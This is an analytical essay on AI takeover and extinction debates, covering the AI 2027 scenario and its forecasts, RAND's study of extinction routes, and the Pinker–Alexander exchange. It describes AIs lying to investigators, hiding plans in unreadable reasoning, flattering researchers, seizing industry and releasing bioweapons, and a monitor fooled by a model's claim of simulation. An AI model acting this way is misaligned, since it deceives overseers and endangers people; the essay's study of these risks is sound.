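In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which gives such good advice that officials keep extending its authority, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to control the future. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own government about the other side's weapons. Both countries let AI run special industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a shared successor, but the old AIs designed it and it serves them. People live comfortably on government payments until mid-2030, when the AI wants the land they occupy and releases biological weapons.

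The story combines three of the four doomer claims. People first lose their work and influence to an AI that is indifferent to them, and it kills them only after they have stopped mattering. Whether such an attack could really kill everyone is a separate question, and the authors don't attach much importance to the method. In the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the outcome is "overdetermined" once everybody defers to AIs with the wrong goals.

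### The vote that separates the endings

In the "slowdown" ending, two members of the same committee vote differently, and it decides 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Investigators question isolated copies, which contradict one another's lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to think in readable English. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then, and its goals are still wrong, but people can see what it is planning. Researchers read the thoughts of one flawed model after another and learn how to train one with the goals they intended. To stay ahead of China, the president transfers other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

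The vote saves people only if a few months are enough to solve alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the group tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required too much cooperation between countries. They thought the race ending was more likely, and included the other partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They don't recommend it. In that ending, ten to twenty executives and officials end up controlling a superintelligence, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world, which is the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

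A pause would be harder still if the race were closer. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, so a company that stopped alone for a few months would lose its lead. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, with slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The real industry has therefore begun to discuss the choice in the story well before anyone has an Agent-4.

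### Where the date came from

The authors first estimated when AI would be able to do all of a company's coding. They relied on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability. It had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take people years. The authors then allowed for real work being messier than METR's tasks.

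For the later stages, the authors estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and shortened the time according to how much AI would speed up the research. A step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes progress ten times as fast. In the scenario, this leads from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. The authors thought this stretch could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

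Their mode, or single most likely year, was 2027. This is different from the median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. If 2027 has a 20% chance, no other year has more than 12%, and the chances for later years trail off slowly, then 2027 is the best single guess but will probably be wrong. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the group began writing and had moved later by the time they published, but changing the dates throughout the story would have been a lot of work. They added a note about this in November 2025, but the title made some misunderstanding inevitable.

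The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the calculation in detail. Much of the criticism concerns the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple example shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI can now do 15-minute tasks and needs to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That takes 13 doublings. At a steady four months each, they take 52 months. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 30. The total for *any* number of doublings is then

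4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite within 40 months wherever it starts. If today's AI could do only one-second tasks, it would still reach 2,000 hours in about 36 months. A forecast that hardly changes when AI is 900 times worse depends more on the chosen curve than on the data.

The authors' reason for this kind of curve is that a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills. But this doesn't show that the doublings speed up by 10% or that the speed-up has already begun. The essay *The practical value of flawed models* calls titotal's critique phenomenal, and the essay's writer had already set the chance of such a curve to roughly zero when trying out the model.

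Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared and released a revised model, which titotal said addressed only some of the objections. Further changes in July 2025 moved the median back by a year and a half. The authors also had to correct a well-known graph whose curve they had drawn wrongly. Lifland argued that a flawed model still shows readers where an estimate comes from and gives others something to improve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data. It bothered titotal most that people were basing life decisions on such models. The warning is fair, although anyone choosing a long degree course has to assume something about the next ten years. The authors have since conceded much of the technical criticism. By 2026 they wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and gave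 more weight to another method.

### How the predictions have held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and a later update from the AI Futures Project gives a range of 70 to 90%.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
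| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Zero to two months |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China merges its AI projects under state control from mid-2026 | No sign of it |

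The authors graded their own predictions, and the score depends on how they average. The February figure would have been 75% or 84% if they had averaged individual predictions instead of categories. But other forecasters made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents also overestimated AI performance on the coding test, and they underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half.

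Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. They now mainly forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. If progress ran at 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that other experts also thought it might come that soon.

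This is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as fantasy, but it covers the easier part. AI 2027 based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends, and warned that everything after that was much less certain. The intelligence explosion was to begin in 2027, so the record doesn't test it yet.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best early evidence was a randomised trial by METR, which found that experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use the AI coding tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them,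 but that bias would have had to grow a great deal in seven months to explain the whole increase.

A speedup in coding also produces a much smaller speedup in research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher's work overall is only 1.6 times as fast. Experiments still have to wait for computing power.

The group's newer forecast starts from this evidence. Let u be the speed-up in coding, so that u − 1 is the part AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is 2 today, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from the summer of 2026. If AI makes programmers only 1.1 times as fast today, the same calculation gives 38 months. Unlike the earlier curve, this one gives sensibly different dates for different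 starting points, but it still assumes the trend will continue. The group found it encouraging that forecasts based on coding speed, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the parameters for all of them, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own research. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray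 Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true if research is getting harder and AI's help is keeping progress steady. They still conflict on how much of the recent improvement came from AI, and a company may want to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview. The measurement showing steady progress is the better evidence, because an intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate, and DeepMind looked for acceleration and didn't find it.

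### The claim that nothing of the kind has happened

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence contradicts the whole idea. He says that AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both present humanity's destruction or obsolescence as almost certain, which is wrong about AI 2027 because it has two endings. His main argument is better. Nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. El Louadi says that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people came up with every major advance from 2023 to 2025. He also says that returns were diminishing, as yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

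The exam figures don't show that progress is slowing. Nobody can score more than 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so their gains had to shrink. On METR's time horizon, which has no ceiling, progress became faster over the same years. The claim that AI contributes no research of its own is also out of date. Working alone, Claude has found ways to improve other models' behaviour. In preliminary tests cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts at judging which research ideas would work. El Louadi also wrote that catastrophic failures were becoming rarer by orders of magnitude each year, but a few months later AI agents began breaking into real companies.

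His narrower claim, that nobody has observed a self-sustaining loop, is stronger, and DeepMind's October report supports it. But sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one, because until very recently no AI could do any AI research. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team saw no chain reaction in its smaller piles of uranium and graphite, but used measurements on them to predict how large a pile would start one. The comparison doesn't show that AI has such a threshold, but if it has one, the lack of an explosion below it isn't reassuring.

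El Louadi also points out that chatbots flatter their users, which doesn't look like cold pursuit of power. In AI 2027, flattery is part of the problem because Agent-3 tells researchers what they want to hear, so they never learn what is wrong with it.

### AI as Normal Technology

The main rival forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared in the same month as AI 2027. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control. They argue that after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rebuild their work around them. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories. They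 expect hospitals and courts to be slower still, since mistakes there hurt people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. People are powerful because they have tools and institutions, and AI is one more tool. They doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at predicting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They don't think controlling AI requires perfect alignment, because companies can limit an AI's permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. An AI that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

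The AI 2027 group replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people are adopting AI much faster than earlier inventions, often without waiting for their employers. Slow adoption by hospitals also wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because it would take place inside one company. That answers the argument about adoption, but research has bottlenecks too, and AI 2027 includes them. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers, but research speeds up only 50-fold because experiments need computing power. If the same workforce sped up research only threefold, superintelligence would take years instead of months, and the two forecasts would be much more alike.

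In the summer of 2026, failures showed up first in smaller matters, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. But companies kept giving agents more freedom after seeing those failures, as people do in AI 2027.

In November 2025, members of both groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds an AI that can do everything people can, and that such an AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should put today's AI in charge of critical systems, and that governments should require more openness and watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They disagreed about whether AI that capable is likely to arrive this decade.

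Kokotajlo also debated Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable, with Patel as host. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI better than any human expert at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

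### What a detailed story can show

Every detail in a story makes the whole story less likely. If each of six main steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is 26%. Adding ten details that each have a 50% chance lowers it to about one in 4,000. Yet details often make a story seem more likely to readers. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow as more likely than a break in relations for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

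A story without unlikely events would be unrealistic too. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include it, but it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years. He thinks AI 2027 may have had too few strange events. The authors also chose specific goals for Agent-4, even though Lifland recalled giving those goals only a 10 or 20% chance. Without goals, they couldn't have worked out what it would do next.

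The probability of the exact story is therefore close to zero and is a poor measure of the risk. The risk depends on how many other stories end the same way. The story could work without the theft of Agent-2, for instance, because competition between American companies might create the same pressure. Writing the story down made it possible to check which steps are necessary, and gave critics dates and numbers to attack. Writing it down can't show that the remaining steps are likely, though a vivid story may persuade people that they are.

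The ending depends partly on whether people can read the AIs' reasoning. Agent-4 can hide its plans largely because it thinks in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice bad goals much more easily, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Today's models still write down much of their reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without doing so, which is a step towards the scenario's "race" ending.

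## Could an AI kill everyone? The RAND study of the physical means

AI 2027 ends with biological weapons, but its authors thought the method hardly mattered. RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, devoted a study to the method. Michael Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, writes that he proposed the study as a sceptic who worried more about pandemics and nuclear war. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

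### When billions die and people survive

A catastrophe can be worse than anything in history and still fall far short of extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which would leave around three billion alive. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill 99.99994% of people to leave only 5,000.

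Where the survivors live matters as well as how many there are. Five thousand people on one island could farm and raise children together, but if they were scattered in pairs across the continents, they might never meet. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND researchers warn that survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first catastrophe.

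### Nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming

The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to refute this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

The RAND study judged nuclear weapons the least likely route to extinction. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but even if an AI fired them all, the explosions couldn't reach everybody and the fallout couldn't contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, which small mammals survived without stores of grain. The researchers took seriously the possibility that an AI could start a nuclear war, for instance by deceiving the people who can order a launch, but they found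 "no plausible way" for it to cause extinction by doing so.

They couldn't rule out disease. Vermeer writes that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help to spread it around the world. The main difficulty would be reaching everybody. The number of survivors is

8.2 billion × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

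If the disease killed everyone it infected but didn't infect one person in a thousand, 8.2 million people would survive. Many communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard about the disease. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, closed its borders in 2020 and had no local spread of Covid-19 until November 2022. An AI would have to find and kill people in places like that after the societies that kept its machines running had collapsed. The researchers said humanity could end this way, but they couldn't say whether it was likely.

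Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, releasing a quantity that weighs less than the plastic people make each year could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, but The Sociable also quotes the report as acknowledging that AI's contribution is unclear. A government could in principle do this without AI.

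Such a project would be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions fell. Overheating the planet would take thousands of times as much gas. Even if the plotters stored all the gas and released it only at the end, they would have to hide an enormous industry from its suppliers and workers.

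A team of sceptics tried to show that AI couldn't cause extinction, but failed for two of the three methods. Vermeer says causing extinction would be very hard, though not completely impossible.

### The four abilities an AI would need

Whatever the method, the researchers think an AI would need four things:

1. the goal of causing human extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
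3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They expect the attempt to fail if any of these is missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that people will build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The fourth requirement is the hardest for an AI to meet soon. Data centres need power stations, spare parts and new chips, and human workers provide all of these. An AI that killed its maintainers would probably stop working before it reached the last survivors. It would have to wait until robots could do the maintenance, as the AIs in AI 2027 do. RAND warns in a separate paper that combining advanced AI with highly mobile robots could add to national security risks, though it expects the benefits of such robots to be greater. If an AI does have to meet the fourth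 requirement, the number of factories and power stations that can run without staff is a better warning sign than AI exam scores.

The first requirement conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which people die because an AI is indifferent to them. The RAND researchers say that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for the three methods they studied, because each would need further deliberate steps to kill the survivors. But a species can go extinct without anyone intending it. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo in the seventeenth century, although nobody had planned to. People are much more adaptable than dodos, but an AI that gradually took over all the farmland could starve everyone without having their deaths as a goal. A person could also give an AI the goal of killing everyone.

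Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. This is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it doesn't follow from the team's physical analysis. A temporary halt would also only delay the benefits. His other recommendations are easier to accept, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for new diseases would all make extinction less likely, whether or not AI was the cause.

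### From catastrophe to permanent loss

The RAND team considered only extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also examine the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. They describe how each could happen and which safeguards would have to fail first.

They argue that extinction would take more than AI wrecking the world's institutions, because something would also have to kill the people who no longer depended on them. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of getting it back. A government that lets AI run its tax office hasn't permanently lost control of it if it still has officials who could take the work back.

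They express the total risk as a sum:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes once a worldwide catastrophe has happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of a gradual, permanent loss of control is 3%. The risk from a catastrophe is then 0.5% (10% × 5%), and the total risk is 3.5%. With these invented numbers, somebody who studied only wars and pandemics would miss six-sevenths of the risk.

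Sienicki and Sienicki ask five questions about an AI acting on its own: what it is capable of, how much it can do without approval, what it can reach, how long it can keep going, and how well it adapts when people resist. Being weak in one of these areas doesn't make a system safe, since a single action could do great damage. Several barriers also stand between a capable AI and a permanent disaster, including testing before release, limits on access, regulation, people's ability to intervene, and society's ability to recover.

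The warning that these barriers may fail together is especially useful. If six barriers each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all six fail once in a million cases. If a shared weakness also has a 1% chance of defeating every barrier at once, the danger is about 10,000 times greater. Anthropic's monitoring system had a weakness of this kind when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's mistaken argument that its environment was simulated.

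They treat the off switch the same way. It works if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the machines responsible, and won't cause something worse by turning them off. But switching off the original system doesn't stop copies elsewhere or undo orders that people have already carried out.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these quantities, and most of their equations only list things that might matter, so their analysis can't be used to work out how likely extinction is. They do show that evidence of a dangerous AI is not yet evidence of a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe may not be permanent.

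### Intelligence and physical power

Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, thinks many stories of extinction confuse intelligence with power. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* in September 2026, he ranked five such stories from vaguest to most precise, which he thinks is also the order from least to most probable. The first is that AI will kill people in some way they can't imagine, and the second is Bostrom's paperclip factory. According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the other three involve engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation, and social disruption caused by misinformation.

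Walsh replies to the paperclip story that an AI would need planning permission to cover the planet with factories. Even if it got permission, the public would protest, opponents would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Being clever doesn't remove these obstacles, which many clever people also face.

Milton Mueller, who has studied information policy for four decades, makes a related argument in the Journal of Cyber Policy article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Its subtitle calls such AI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He denies that a machine with superior powers of calculation would automatically gain unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. He argues that society decides how far AI can go, and that policymakers should deal with each application separately. In Georgia Tech's account of the article,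 he complains that people dazzled by how AI works are bad at putting it in its social and historical context.

Both are right that intelligence is not enough, since even a brilliant mathematician can't order soldiers to move. But Walsh's obstacles work best against an AI that asks for permission, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in without authorization. They could reach only digital systems, though, and a factory still needs land, materials and builders, so the objection remains strong against an AI with only an internet connection. It gets weaker if people give AI systems money, machinery and the right to make decisions because the systems are useful. In that case, the choices Mueller expects society to make could themselves transfer power to AI.

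Marcus complains instead that he has never seen a doomer explain "with nuance and sophistication" how machines would kill every human being, even if they were superintelligent, were trying to take over, and could not be unplugged. He also thinks doomers know nothing about war, although they are in effect predicting one between people and machines.

The complaint fairly describes much of the popular debate, which often goes straight from "smarter than us" to "everyone dies". But RAND, which has studied war for decades, had tried to fill in the missing step sixteen months before Marcus wrote. Its researchers found large obstacles that doomers seldom discuss, but they also found two routes they couldn't dismiss.

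### Taking control before killing anyone

An AI might gain power long before it harmed anybody. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes an AI that immediately plans to destroy humanity from one that takes control by accumulating social and economic power. The AIs in AI 2027 gain power gradually, and already run robot factories by the time they kill anyone. An AI like this could acquire the four abilities more easily, because people would have given it the second and helped it build the fourth.

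The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes a similar argument against the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill the whole population, because they need only break its ability to resist. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

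The figure makes conquest look too easy. About 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in the fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could have bombed more cities. An AI would first have to acquire something equally frightening. But the occupation that followed supports the argument. Over the following years the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews, using the Dutch state's records and officials to find them, and most of the killing came after resistance had become very difficult.

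The Observatory also suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would need robots to begin an attack, but the AI would still need them to maintain its machines once everyone was dead.

Some readers objected that the Observatory's reply changed the subject to losing control, when RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone. The reply doesn't refute RAND's calculations, but it is a reasonable argument about the danger, because a plan that is impossible against eight billion people who can fight back may be easy against people who have already lost control. However, the reply makes the case for extinction depend more on motive. An AI in secure control would no longer need to kill people to protect itself, so it would need another reason, such as wanting their land.

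### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods RAND chose. RAND recognised that a capable attacker might combine several, but a superintelligence might also use one that nobody has invented. Walsh calls this argument an "annoying catch-22" and compares it to asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. If only a superintelligence can foresee what one would do, no human can check the claim.

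The argument is correct that a list of known methods can't set a limit on unknown ones. A careful list, made in 1900, of all the ways to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. Failing to find a method is more reassuring when the search was likely to find one. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some unknown method would work. If the researchers would have found it nine times out of ten, their failure should lower your estimate to 9%. If they would have found it only three times out of ten, your estimate should still be 41%. The second case is closer to the truth for inventions that are by definition beyond human ability.

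This is also a problem for Walsh's ranking. "We'll never know" covers every method that isn't on his list, so he can call it the least probable only if he has reason to think the list is nearly complete. His only reassurance is that superintelligence may still be some distance away, and he admits that AI's recent success with one of the hardest known problems in mathematics makes this less comforting.

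But not knowing what an AI could do is a reason to be uncertain, not to be nearly sure that everyone would die. The dog that can't imagine a nuclear war also can't tell whether its owner has any missiles. People who make the argument often reply that they can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting its moves. They can, but only because the game starts from a position the program can win. No program can checkmate an opponent when it has only a king left. People disagree about whether a superintelligence would start from a winning position against humanity.

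Even an unknown method would need energy, materials and probably experiments, which take time. It would have to reach people on remote islands, and the machines would have to keep working until it did. For this reason, RAND's list of abilities is more useful than its list of methods. Governments can't watch for a weapon that nobody has imagined, but they can find out which AI systems control laboratories or chemical plants, and whether those places could keep running without staff.

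## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argue about superintelligence, autumn 2026

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, also argued in public, mainly about how much an AI could do just by being cleverer than people. Pinker has been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to an onstage debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward quick retorts and reduce a complicated subject to two sides, and put his case in writing instead. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November.

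### Intelligence as a mechanism

Pinker's first argument is that doomers have "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence". He thinks they treat it as a quantity that rises from animals through dull people, clever people and AI to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The forum post *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow* quotes his line from *Enlightenment Now* that "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

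He developed the point in 2022, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) discusses a definition of intelligence from that debate, "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, a system's intelligence depends partly on its environment. For example, a satnav is excellent at finding routes but useless in a kitchen. Pinker asked why anyone should care whether the best driverless car would also be a good babysitter.

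In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says he needs nothing so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, Pinker's long answer repeats that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir.

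Pinker and Alexander are arguing about different claims here, because Pinker attacks omniscience and Alexander doesn't defend it. An AI could be ignorant of many things and still out-plan every government. Pinker is right that AI is a mechanism with limits, but so is a human brain, and that doesn't show which has the higher limits. There is also some reason to doubt that AI will stop at our level, because data centres don't share the brain's limits on power (about 20 watts) and size (it must fit through the birth canal).

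The point about experiments is stronger, because intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed but can't reduce it to zero. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples is contaminated, and a test can show whether a mixture of samples contains the contamination. Somebody who tests the samples one at a time may need 1,023 tests. A cleverer person tests a mixture of half the samples to learn which half contains the bad one, then keeps halving in the same way, and needs only ten tests. But nobody, however intelligent, can be sure of finding it in nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

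How much this slows an AI down depends on the subject. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started out knowing only the rules of Go and was better than any human after three days of playing itself. It could run millions of experiments because simulating a game of Go takes very little computing. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a proof. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

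A drug trial is different because somebody has to wait to see whether the patients get better. In some subjects, even perfect reasoning soon stops helping. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. The political writer Richard Hanania, whose emails with Pinker appear in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns in general. That is probably true of forecasting politics, where accidents matter a lot. The argument is much weaker for software, because an AI can write, run and fix a program within minutes, and software is where the intelligence explosion is supposed to start.

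### Pinker's predictions

Alexander also argues from Pinker's record of doubting AI, which he says goes back to around the time of GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that language models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two, then added another. Alexander expected bigger models to get such questions right, and he says Pinker expected them not to. GPT-4 got them right. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time Alexander wrote his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

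Pinker did get these wrong, and each time he took a current model's mistake as a sign of what such models could never do. A mistake does reveal something about the model that makes it, but it has been a poor guide to what the next model can do. Whether AI has improved "exponentially" depends on the measure, but METR's time horizon has grown exponentially for years.

The misses suggest that the view of intelligence as a set of mechanisms is of little use for forecasting. If that view is compatible with both a model that can't add one trophy to two and a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics, no one can use it to predict what AI will be unable to do in 2030. The misses don't refute the view, though, because engineers can improve mechanisms too.

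### Do abilities rise together?

Alexander's other evidence is about *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in IQ tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The simplest model of a person's score on a test is

score = λ × *g* + *e*

where *g* is the person's general ability, λ is how much the test depends on it, and *e* is everything specific to that test, including luck. With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their two λs. If both are 0.7, the correlation is 0.49, and *g* accounts for 49% of the differences between people on each test.

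As Alexander points out, Pinker accepts *g* in humans and has written about it. Alexander argues that rats have something similar and that it also appears when researchers compare species. One study he cites, by Simon Reader and colleagues, collected published reports of primates using tools, solving new problems and learning from one another. Species that often did one of these things tended to do the others. A second, by Evan MacLean and colleagues, gave 36 species two tests of self-control, one of which was reaching round a transparent tube to get food instead of grabbing straight at it. Animals with larger brains did better, but this supports Alexander's argument less than he suggests, because two tests of self-control can't show much about whether all mental abilities go together.

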